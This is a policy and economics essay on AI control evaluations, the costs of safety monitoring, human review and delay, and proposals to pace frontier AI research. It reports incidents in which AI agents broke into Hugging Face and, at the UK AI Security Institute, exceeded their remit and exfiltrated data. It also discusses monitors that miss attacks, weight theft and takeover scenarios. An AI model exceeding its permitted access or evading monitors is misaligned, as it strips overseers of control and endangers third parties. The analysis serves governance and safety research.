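Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made a related complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. She argued that employees tell evaluators what they are missing. Talking to employees would also help a red team, since staff are likely to know which safeguards people routinely bypass. OpenAI replied that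 no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Much of this first work concerns alignment. Transluce is checking how well OpenAI's tests capture deception and similar behaviour, and Apollo Research is investigating whether models attempt subversion and whether training encourages it. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), a later proposal from Apollo's staff, relates more closely to control. It lists six claims for evaluators to test, including that monitors cover every internal deployment, that they would detect a rogue deployment, and that the company can trust the monitors themselves.

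But monika_j and Hobbhahn deliberately leave out measures that contain an agent or block its actions. They ask whether the company would notice an attack and disclose it properly. A company could satisfy all six claims and still fail a control evaluation if its monitor raised the alarm only after the agent had copied the weights.

### Verify the claims or publish the evidence first?

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators start from a developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. It also warns that these evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on what a company decides to build.

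Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks verification is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general to prove or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. The field also lacks settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. She wants third parties to investigate as scientists do, by forming hypotheses about risk, finding ways to test them and publishing as much of the evidence as possible.

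Cotra sees three benefits in publication. Companies rarely share details with competitors in private, so public reports are the main way they learn which safety practices work elsewhere. Scientists outside the industry could also join the debate over standards, and they stand to gain less from moving fast than company employees. Finally, readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one. She accepts limits on publication. METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

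Cotra's objection to verification applies only partly to control evaluations. A claim such as "this stand-in attacker beats these measures in 2% of attempts" is precise, and another red team could check it. But her doubts apply fully to the assumptions behind that figure, especially that the stand-in is as capable as the real model. They also apply to the pass mark, because regulators do not yet have results from many companies to show what is achievable.

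A regulator could therefore begin by requiring developers to run control evaluations and publish the results, and set a pass mark later. That would produce the evidence Cotra wants, but until the pass mark took effect, a company with a terrible result could continue as before. Control results are also risky to publish in full, because a complete account of a successful attack might help the next attacker, so some details would have to go only to evaluators and the regulator.

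### Proposed rules and the bills in Congress

Laws and official guidance already use capability thresholds. METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, quotes two examples. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define tiers of risk by what models can do, and allows them to consider a model's tendencies too.

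Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed going further. In an essay in the autumn of 2026, he called for embedded evaluators, a governed pace of AI development and coordination with China. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for legislation on frontier AI. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over its own development completely, and would provide for pacing more generally.

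A control evaluation would fit under risk assessment or testing. But Amodei includes speed limits in addition to the tests, which suggests that he would not rely on safety tests alone. He also rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect a company from liability. A developer that passed its control evaluation and then caused harm through carelessness could then still have to pay damages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but considers even Anthropic's safety practices far from adequate.

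OpenAI's proposal combines capability limits with a test of safeguards. According to an AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants limits on how far AI systems can exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the first check would concern how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI has not specified the first limit or how a developer would pass the check, so it is unclear whether developers would face a stand-in attacker.

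No major proposal in Congress to regulate frontier AI had become law by early December 2026. That month, the news outlet Transformer compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

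None of these provisions requires a developer to pass a control evaluation. A regulator might include one in its evaluations, or it might use only capability tests. Under the MONITOR Act, it could perhaps refuse approval to a developer whose control measures had failed against a stand-in attacker, but a decision made at release would come too late to prevent harm from earlier internal use. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would be better placed to test the measures around unreleased models, provided the regulator gave them a list of harms and a pass mark.

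## What safety measures cost a developer

A developer that had to pass control evaluations would pay for its safety measures every day its models ran, and again each time a red team tested them. Developers have published only fragments of this bill. It has six parts: computing power for monitoring, human review, delay, legitimate work that the measures wrongly block, uses that the developer gives up altogether, and the evaluation itself. Together they make up the safety tax, t:

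t = 1 − (useful output with the measures ÷ useful output without them)

In the earlier invented example, an honest agent completed 4,000 tasks with the measures off and 3,900 with them on, so t is 2.5%. But that figure leaves out the cost of the monitor and the reviewers. A fair comparison would measure how much useful work the company gets for the same total spending, and the loss measured that way can be much larger.

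### Computing power for monitoring

The most useful public figure comes from OpenAI, which began running a new monitoring system on its riskiest work after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI will not bill customers for it.

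If the company has a fixed amount of computing power, an overhead of 20% means a tax t of about 17%, because every 100 units of useful work now need 120 units in total and output falls to 100/120 of what it was. The tax on the whole company also depends on how much of its work the monitor covers. If the monitor covered a third of the work, the overhead would average 6.7% and t would be about 6%.

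Reducing coverage is therefore an easy but dangerous way to save money, since unmonitored agents add no monitoring costs. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) say that their internal report on last summer's outside test focused on what fraction of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and whether agents could disable or subvert the monitoring system.

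The cost of a safety measure, given as a percentage, means little unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies publish how they use their computing power, and illustrate such a disclosure with made-up figures. In their example, classifiers that check for misuse take 4% of the company's computing power and serving customers takes 21%, so the classifiers add about a fifth to the computing power used to serve customers.

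Developers can reduce the cost by running cheap checks before expensive ones. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers, from probes on the model's internal activity to an automated investigation, followed by a human response. Suppose a thorough AI reviewer would add 40% to the cost of each task. If a probe that adds 1% could clear 95% of tasks, the reviewer would check only the other 5%, and the total overhead would fall to 3%. However, the reviewer would not check any attack that the probe had cleared.

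### Human review

Suppose a company's agents do 200,000 tasks a day under a monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.5%. The monitor wrongly flags 1,000 tasks a day. If a person needs ten minutes to clear each one, the company needs about 167 hours of review a day. That takes 21 full-time reviewers if each can read attentively for eight hours a day, or 28 if each can manage only six.

The company can change this cost by adjusting how suspicious a task must look before the monitor flags it. The table assumes eight-hour days, and its catch rates are also invented.

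| False alarm rate | Tasks to review each day | Full-time reviewers | Share of attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200 | 5 | 80% |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 21 | 94% |
| 2% | 4,000 | 84 | 98% |
| 5% | 10,000 | 209 | 99% |

If the company loosens the threshold so that only very suspicious tasks raise an alarm, it saves 16 salaries, but the monitor misses 20 attacks in a hundred instead of 6. Tightening it from 0.5% to 2% requires 63 more reviewers and catches four more attacks in a hundred. The next step requires another 125 reviewers and catches one more. Whether catching that one is worth 125 salaries depends on the harm it would do. It clearly isn't worth it if the attack would put a flaw in an invoice template, but it might be if the attack would steal a frontier model's weights.

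The catch rates also hold only if reviewers recognise every real attack they review. If the company tightened the threshold to 2% and kept its 21 reviewers, they would have two and a half minutes for each alarm instead of ten. The company might then catch fewer attacks, even though the monitor's calculated catch rate would be higher.

OpenAI's reported load is far lighter than the one in this example. According to IT Brief UK, the company monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by red-teaming, and no real session reached the highest severity level. That is fewer than seven alerts a day, from at most one session in 10,000. At ten minutes each, one person could review them all in about a month, though a serious investigation would presumably take much longer.

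A light review load can mean that a monitor is precise or that it misses a lot. OpenAI said that its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the think tank GovAI, objects that this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. It adds that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag staged attacks, but not how many of the flagged attacks get through the later filters to a human reviewer. Outsiders therefore can't place either company in a table like the one above, which would require the review load and the share of attacks that reach a reviewer, both measured at the same threshold.

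### Delay

A company has to pay its reviewers, and review also slows the agent down if it has to wait for an answer. The GovAI report describes a way to avoid the wait by having people examine flagged activity after the agent has acted. Review then adds almost no delay, but it can prevent only harms that take longer to happen than the review does. GovAI wants companies to report the time between an attack and its detection, which would show how much protection they gave up for speed.

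Safety work can also delay the release of a whole model. Suppose a new model would be in use for 26 weeks before its successor replaced it, and its release is delayed by two. Those two weeks are 7.7% of the total, but the company can keep using the previous model in the meantime. If that model does 80% as much useful work, the company loses only a fifth of the 7.7%, or about 1.5% of the new model's output. A delay therefore causes little loss when models improve slowly, and a large one when each model is much better than the last.

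Companies already keep new models in-house for a while before releasing them. Delaney and colleagues report about six months for GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Companies also use those periods to improve the model, and their own staff can work with it, so not all of that time counts as safety tax. A developer would lose more per week to a control evaluation required before internal deployment, because nobody could use the model for anything else during the test.

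A developer may have to pause training if its safety measures aren't ready in time, as OpenAI did in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company was strengthening its safeguards after the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Constantin reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release for two weeks, while it hardened and red-teamed its research systems. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, though smaller training jobs continued. By late October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* was discussing the resumption of frontier training with stronger defences.

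The pause also tied up people and computers. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company shifted resources towards safety. Anthropic said it had no need to slow down, so OpenAI diverted these resources while a close competitor did not.

### The institute's pause

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lost more time than that after an incident on 28 July 2026, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a cyber evaluation. AISI had run the task 122 times across several models, and agents had gone beyond their remit in ten of those runs. Staff contained the incident within about an hour. AISI stopped all related evaluations, then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had strengthened its security.

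AISI promised three changes before restarting evaluations: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring of evaluations, and a review of how it designs evaluations and their environments. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the first phase was complete and that most evaluation activity could resume that week, after an interruption of about nine weeks. Several of the institute's teams had worked on the changes, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and more work remained.

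So an organisation whose main job is testing dangerous models lost about nine weeks of its most sensitive tests because of an incident that took an hour to contain. It still produced some output, such as the results from simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra that it published in late September. It has not said how many evaluations it missed, so outsiders cannot calculate t for those weeks.

The institute is not a developer, and some of this loss is a cost of the incident rather than part of a safety tax. If the institute had built real-time monitoring and tighter internet controls before July, it would still have paid for the engineering, but it could probably have avoided most of the interruption. The case is good evidence that adding safety measures in a hurry is expensive, but much weaker evidence of what they cost to run once they exist.

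### Blocked work and forbidden uses

False alarms reduce output only if the flagged work never gets done. Suppose reviewers at the invented company clear 95% of the 1,000 wrongly flagged tasks and mistakenly reject the other 50. The company would lose 0.025% of a day's work, a negligible amount.

Some kinds of work may lose more than the average suggests, because false alarms aren't spread evenly across tasks. An agent that repairs a security hole has to read the same code, and sometimes run the same commands, as one that exploits it. If all 50 rejected tasks were security repairs, and the company needed 500 such repairs a day, it would lose a tenth of them. The formula therefore works only if "useful output" measures the value of finished tasks, not just their number.

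Restricting access can cost more than false alarms do, and it probably did in the example with 4,000 tasks. A stricter company may decide that some work, such as maintaining the computers that run the monitor, is too dangerous to give to an agent. People or a weaker model can often do that work instead, and then the company loses only the agent's advantage over them.

The loss from forbidding some uses is the hardest part of the tax to measure. A company can count the tasks that its monitor blocked, but not the projects that employees never proposed because they knew the rules forbade them. It could estimate this loss by briefly allowing a forbidden use under close supervision and measuring what it gained. For the most dangerous uses, that experiment would run the risk that the rule is meant to prevent.

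### The evaluation itself

Computing power is probably a small part of the cost of a control evaluation. For the invented company, 3,000 trials equal 1.5% of one day's tasks. Stand-in attackers may need far more computing power than ordinary agents, but even if each trial used a hundred times as much as a normal task, the whole test would use less than 1% of what the company's agents use in six months.

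Saving money by limiting the stand-in attacker's computing power would be a mistake, because it may make a developer's safety measures look better than they are. AISI has found that agents' apparent capabilities change when they are allowed to use more computing power in a test. A safer way to save money is to stop testing once more trials would add little. AISI has released a free tool that continues an evaluation where the results are uncertain and ends it where they are precise or stable enough.

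Skilled labour is a larger expense. The outside test of OpenAI's monitoring took two people, Rein and Kaufman, three weeks, plus interviews with about a dozen researchers and engineers, and produced a 61-page report. They found several new vulnerabilities, so the six weeks of labour seem well spent. But they tested only the monitoring system. A full control evaluation also needs realistic tasks, a stand-in attacker, a way to score the harm and perhaps a separate group to hide weaknesses for the red team to find.

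The results also go out of date quickly. Rein and Kaufman examined the system as it stood on 21 July and did not evaluate changes that OpenAI was already making. Because a rule like the draft criterion requires repeated tests, a developer would have to fund its red team permanently.

### Adding up the parts

The hypothetical company can estimate the total cost of its safety measures if it assumes that computing power costs $1 per task, a reviewer costs $600 a day, and each evaluation costs $1 million.

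| Part of the tax | Assumption | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Adds 20% to computing costs | $40,000 a day |
| Human review | 21 reviewers | $12,600 a day |
| Evaluation | One every six months | $5,500 a day |
| Blocked work and restricted access | 2.5% of output lost | Output × 0.975 |
| Delay | Two weeks in 26 with the older model | Output × 0.985 |
| Uses given up | 5% of output lost | Output × 0.95 |

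The three money costs raise daily spending from $200,000 to about $258,100, so each dollar buys 77.5% as much work as before. The three losses of output then reduce that to about 71%, which makes t about 29%. This is the right figure for a company that can't get more money or computing power, because it has to fund monitoring by spending less on the agents.

Now suppose each task is worth $10 to the company, and it can buy as much computing power as it wants. The measures still cost $58,100 a day, but that is 3% of the $2 million of work the agents could do. Adding the 9% of output lost to blocked work, delay and forbidden uses brings t to about 12%.

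The same measures can therefore impose a tax of 12% on a company with computing power to spare and 29% on a company that is short of it. The company that is short would gain most from a monitor that uses less computing power. If the monitor added 5% instead of 20%, the company's tax would fall from 29% to 20%. A company with computing power to spare would gain more from letting its agents safely do work that it now forbids.

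### What scale makes cheaper, and what speed makes dearer

The evaluation costs less per task as a developer runs more tasks. At 200,000 tasks a day it adds less than three cents to the cost of each task, and at two million it would add just over a quarter of a cent. A small developer whose agents did 2,000 tasks a day would pay $2.75 a task for the same test, more than the $1 of computing power that each task needs. The engineering cost of building a monitor also falls per task as the number of tasks grows. A rule that applied equally to all developers would therefore favour the largest companies, unless it covered only models that few small companies have or a public body paid for the red team.

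However, a monitor that reads everything costs more to run when the agents do more, because it uses more computing power. Its share of the total running cost falls only if it becomes cheaper relative to the model it monitors. Developers may reduce that relative cost for a while with layered checks and better monitors, but a more capable model may also need a more capable monitor.

A developer needs more reviewers as its agents do more tasks, because people don't get faster at reviewing. If the invented company's agents did ten times as many tasks with the same false alarm rate, it would need about 209 reviewers instead of 21. To manage with 21, it would have to cut the rate to 0.05%. It could do that without missing more attacks by using a better monitor, but not by loosening the threshold. Tasks are also getting longer. If a reviewer needed an hour instead of ten minutes to follow what an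 agent had done, the original 1,000 alarms would require 125 reviewers.

The cost of waiting rises fastest. Suppose an agent works through a chain of steps, each of which depends on the one before. If the agent spends w minutes on a step, and a share f of steps must wait d minutes for a reviewer, then

loss of speed = fd ÷ (w + fd)

If one step in 200 waits an hour for review, the average delay is 0.3 minutes per step. An agent that takes ten minutes per step loses about 3% of its speed. A newer agent that takes one minute loses 23%, and one that takes six seconds loses 75%, even though the reviews take no longer. An agent that has other work can do it while waiting, so the loss is largest where each result determines the next experiment, as it often does in research.

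Delaney and colleagues warn that AI research running at superhuman speed could strain human oversight in this way. A developer could hire more reviewers to shorten each alarm's wait, but the ten minutes of reading would remain even if reviewers responded instantly. It could let automated monitors clear more of the alarms, but its safety would then depend more on whether it can trust those monitors. Or it could review the agents' work afterwards instead of pausing them, which would keep the measured tax low. However, an agent working a hundred times as fast could do a hundred times as much before anyone read the first alarm.

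## What limits on capability and on AI-run research cost

Safety measures become expensive when agents work much faster than the people who check them. A developer can avoid some of this cost by delaying such agents or keeping them out of its own AI research. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare for such limits. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, called for international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

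The letter did not specify a particular limit. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, identified three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow down is a good response. The letter gave no detailed argument for any of them. IFP thinks the first has some empirical support and the other two rest more on qualitative arguments.

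That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made a fuller case for slowing down. His first reason was that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was the Hugging Face incident. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that behaved no worse than those involved, but was more capable, could take over much of the internet. In 2023 he saw little point in a pause, because the models of the time were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. He now believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

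### Five kinds of limit

A pause forbids companies from improving their most capable models, including those they use only in-house. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes enforcing a pause by making companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Any chips left over would stand idle. Companies would keep their revenue, and customers might get faster service from chips that used to train models, but nobody would get a better model. The rule has gaps, since a company could still generate training data in advance and its engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. The AI Futures Project sees a pause as a stopgap until rules that let training resume are ready.

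A capability ceiling on AI research lets a company build stronger models but not use them to develop the next ones. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, who have both written for the AI Futures Project, call a fixed ceiling a "freeze" in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026). The company loses little at first, but the loss grows with every new model it may sell but not use for its own research. The AI Futures Project thinks a country acting alone could keep a ceiling constant only if it set it fairly high.

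A ceiling can also move as companies release new models. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes letting companies use a model for AI research only after releasing it publicly. Brinton calculates from METR's data that Anthropic's internal models were on average about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index between February and September 2026, so the rule would have removed only that lead. Brinton expects the rule to do little harm to revenue, but admits that it would not slow development enough by itself.

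The rule would also put pressure on a company that was withholding a dangerous model from the public. Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos from the public for four months when *Beware delaying public deployment* appeared. Under Brinton's rule, the company would have had to do its AI research without Mythos or release it sooner. The article warns against delaying a public release unless the company also delays development and internal use.

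A deployment lag makes an AI company's own researchers wait before using its newest model. The AI Futures Project's best guess at a suitable wait is nine months. Customers could buy the model at once, so the company would bear most of the immediate burden. The group would like to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. Safety researchers would then also have to use a nine-month-old model.

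The August proposals would cap research compute by requiring companies to use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The safety share would start at about 5% and rise only once the government was satisfied that companies weren't using it to advance capabilities. In November, Dean and Larsen proposed capping capabilities research directly. In their made-up example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from about a fifth to about half. Customers would get more service immediately but wait longer for better models.

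*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* describes a softer design. Companies would pay a tax that rose with the computing power they used for research. There would be a hard cap on that computing power and a separate limit on any single training run. Below the cap, a company that valued research highly could pay to do more of it. The government would collect revenue but would find the size of the slowdown harder to predict.

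A fixed testing period before internal use would usually be shorter than a deployment lag, but it would block more kinds of work. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests starting with 10 days and possibly rising to 90. During the wait, staff could use the model only for safety testing, and not for routine work such as maintaining the company's billing software. The company could continue training the model, because a ban on training might lead developers to submit fewer versions for testing and would leave research ideas to build up unused. The rule would cover only models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. In an emergency, an auditor could release a model early, for example to counter another model that was already causing damage.

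Ten days is short for a serious test. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Union's Code of Practice, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release, and the outside test of OpenAI's monitoring alone took three weeks. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, and that Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days for AI companies generally. A control evaluation would fit within 60 days but probably not within 14, unless the red team had prepared its tasks beforehand.

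### What researchers lose by using an older model

METR reported in November 2026 that AI's time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. If it doubles every D months, a model that is L months older has a time horizon shorter by a factor of

2^(L/D).

IFP cites a slower doubling time of roughly seven months, so the table shows both.

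| Age of the model compared with the newest | Factor if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Factor if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| 60 days | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 90 days | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 9 months | 5.7 | 2.4 |

If the newest model could handle 20-hour tasks, at METR's rate a model six months older would handle tasks of about 6.3 hours, and one nine months older about 3.5 hours.

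The factor compares the lengths of tasks the two models can do. It doesn't measure how much work they finish, so a company under a nine-month lag would not necessarily lose more than four-fifths of its research. Both models could probably do most half-hour jobs. A researcher could also break a 20-hour job into pieces that the older model could manage, though this would take more planning and checking.

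Research also depends on experiments, and a lag does not reduce the computing power available for them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

If the older model halved the company's effective research labour, progress would slow by about 32%. Under the extreme assumption that labour fell by the full factor of 5.7, progress would slow by 61%.

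The table may also overstate how far behind the older model would be. A lag that slowed research would slow the doubling too, so a nine-month-old model would be closer to the newest one than it is today. METR measures the horizon largely on software tasks, while AI research also requires judgement about which experiments are worth running. A company could measure its loss more directly by randomly assigning the older model to some research teams and comparing what they finished with what the other teams did.

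### How much time the limits buy

Forecasters have tried to estimate how long each limit would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or the "takeoff" in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Gould and Bostock added a 60-day wait to the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model and found a delay of 126 days. A 14-day wait produced a delay of 37 days. The delays are longer than a single wait, presumably because the wait applies to each new AI model. They are still small because researchers continue working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals in their current form would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for.

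A cap on computing power could have a larger effect. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the takeoff by about a year. They think this is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the year to establish a longer-lasting policy. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that a company with a tenth of the research computing power would go through takeoff about six times more slowly, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. If smaller cuts followed the same pattern, a cut from 64% to 15% would make takeoff about three times slower, so a six-month takeoff would last a year and a half.

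A cap on research's share of computing power does not stop the total from growing. If a company's computing power doubled every seven months, its research under the 15% cap would regain its earlier computing power in about 15 months. A government could instead limit the growth of the total. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 7.2 months. However, the model rules out the runaway that many supporters of pacing fear most, in which better software keeps accelerating progress without more computing power.

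How much a compute cap achieves depends on what has driven recent progress. METR estimated that AI accounted for 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's AI research. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would also give them more computing power for experiments. After allowing for that, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half and sees this as a reason for limits on research computing power.

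A cap reduces research as soon as it takes effect, whereas a lag has little effect while models improve slowly, because a nine-month-old model is then almost as good as a new one. The lag becomes more restrictive as improvement speeds up. The AI Futures Project considers this a political advantage of lags, since people who doubt that AI research will speed up dramatically should expect a lag to restrict research very little. The group also thinks slowing the later stages matters more, because the danger is greater then and more capable AIs can make better use of the time. elifland and romeo rate caps as about as good as lags or slightly better, and would ideally use both.

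These estimates are not independent. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, and the same group published Dean and Larsen's estimate, so an error in how the model represents takeoff could affect both.

California may be the first place to try combining a research compute cap with a deployment lag. SB 27, a bill introduced there in December 2026, would impose both from April 2027, but it does not yet set the level of the cap or the length of the lag. It would cover developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and had trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27*. They think it might gain about a year if everything went well.

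The same threshold creates a loophole, because models trained with fewer operations are exempt from the lag. Better algorithms may already let a new small model beat the older, larger ones that the lag would allow, so a company could do its research with small models and barely slow down. Lifland and colleagues would remove or revise the exemption. They also fear that the bill would come too late, because one of the group's forecasters gives even odds that AI will surpass human AI researchers by May 2027.

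### What people lose by waiting

Amodei asks for slower AI progress but regards it as a real loss, because he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. IFP adds that a slowdown might also delay faster economic growth and new technologies. To reduce the loss, it proposes pacing only the riskiest kinds of automated AI research, and only after they cross an agreed threshold. Companies would then move people and computing power to safety research or to spreading existing AI. Under such a rule, capabilities might still improve much faster than they do now.

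*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) discusses how much delay is worth accepting. Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing for himself. He starts from an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers only people alive today. If safe superintelligence would greatly extend their lives, those who die during a delay miss that benefit. Delay is then worthwhile only while it reduces the danger from AI faster than people die of other causes. By this reasoning, Bostrom finds that a delay of a few years might be justified but a decade would not.

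About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Carlsmith also assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year of delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this would be easy for at least the first few years. He also gives great weight to future generations, which makes him more willing to wait.

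The answer therefore depends on how dangerous AI is and how quickly delay makes it safer. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and careful regulation in the US lowers that to around 40%. On Carlsmith's figures, a reduction of 35 points would justify many years of delay. But if the initial risk is 1%, delay can lower it by at most one point, so by the test for people alive today even a two-year delay would do more harm than good. Carlsmith criticises advocates who would restrain AI over a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast safety is improving.

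A regulator could also fund more safety research without slowing capabilities research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, builds an economic model in which the computing power for additional safety research can come from either customers or capabilities research. Taking it from capabilities research gives safety knowledge more time to develop, but customers wait longer for better models. If customers would gain enough from those models, taking the computing power from what they use now causes a smaller loss.

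In Gan's baseline case, using customers' share of computing power for early safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research improved on this by no more than one percentage point. The AI Futures Project's plan is nearly the opposite, since it reserves 70% of computing power for customers and takes the rest of what it needs from research. Gan's numbers depend on how the model represents safety progress, which nobody can yet measure well. But they show that the need for more safety research is not enough by itself to justify a cap, and that supporters also have to show that slower development has benefits of its own.

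### Rivals catching up

A domestic rule would bind every frontier developer in the country, but not their foreign rivals. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at four to eight months, and IFP says Chinese and open-weight models are around eight months behind. Much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped completely, because it would have less to copy. On that estimate, the US could pause alone for roughly a year before losing its lead.

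Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks months are the wrong measure of the US lead over China. The US has about nine times as much AI computing power, an advantage that becomes more valuable as AI does more of the research. If companies in both countries used 64% of their computing power for capabilities research, and American companies then cut their share to 15%, American companies together would still have about twice as much for that research as Chinese companies. This advantage could shrink if export controls failed, or if China pooled its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate, and Parrack considers both objections.

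The choice between racing and waiting also depends on what each country expects the other to do. In an example from Carlsmith, the chance of human extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is certain to rush, the country lowers the risk from 60% to 50% by building it first. But if the rival is willing to wait, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%. Each country therefore has a reason to wait as long as it believes the other will. Carlsmith warns that assuming the other side will cheat can make both sides race. He also notes that the reasoning fails if one government does not believe in the danger at all.

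### What limits offer that safeguards do not

Control measures protect people from a model only while it runs under them. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any monitor or reviewer. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that storing a powerful model's weights is enough to create this risk. Nobody can steal a model that no company has built. The AI Futures Project argues that American companies are far from secure against a foreign government, so racing ahead could give China each new capability soon after an American company develops it. Slowing down while improving security might even leave the US with a larger lead once AI becomes superhuman.

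Some limits lack this benefit. A testing period delays use of the new model but leaves it on the company's computers, where a rival could steal it. A rule that delays training but lets research continue creates a store of better methods that nobody has used yet, which Lifland (2026) calls a "software overhang" in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. A rival could steal these methods too, and the company could use them to make a sudden leap once it was allowed to train again. Lifland therefore wants limits that slow research as well as training runs.

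Limits would also give institutions more time. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that people and governments may not speed up along with AI. Workers could lose their jobs faster than they can retrain, and governments could rush into rules that are too broad or impossible to enforce. A perfect monitor inside an AI company would not help with either problem. Chan and colleagues add that rapid progress could instead push governments to act, so extra time does not guarantee a better response.

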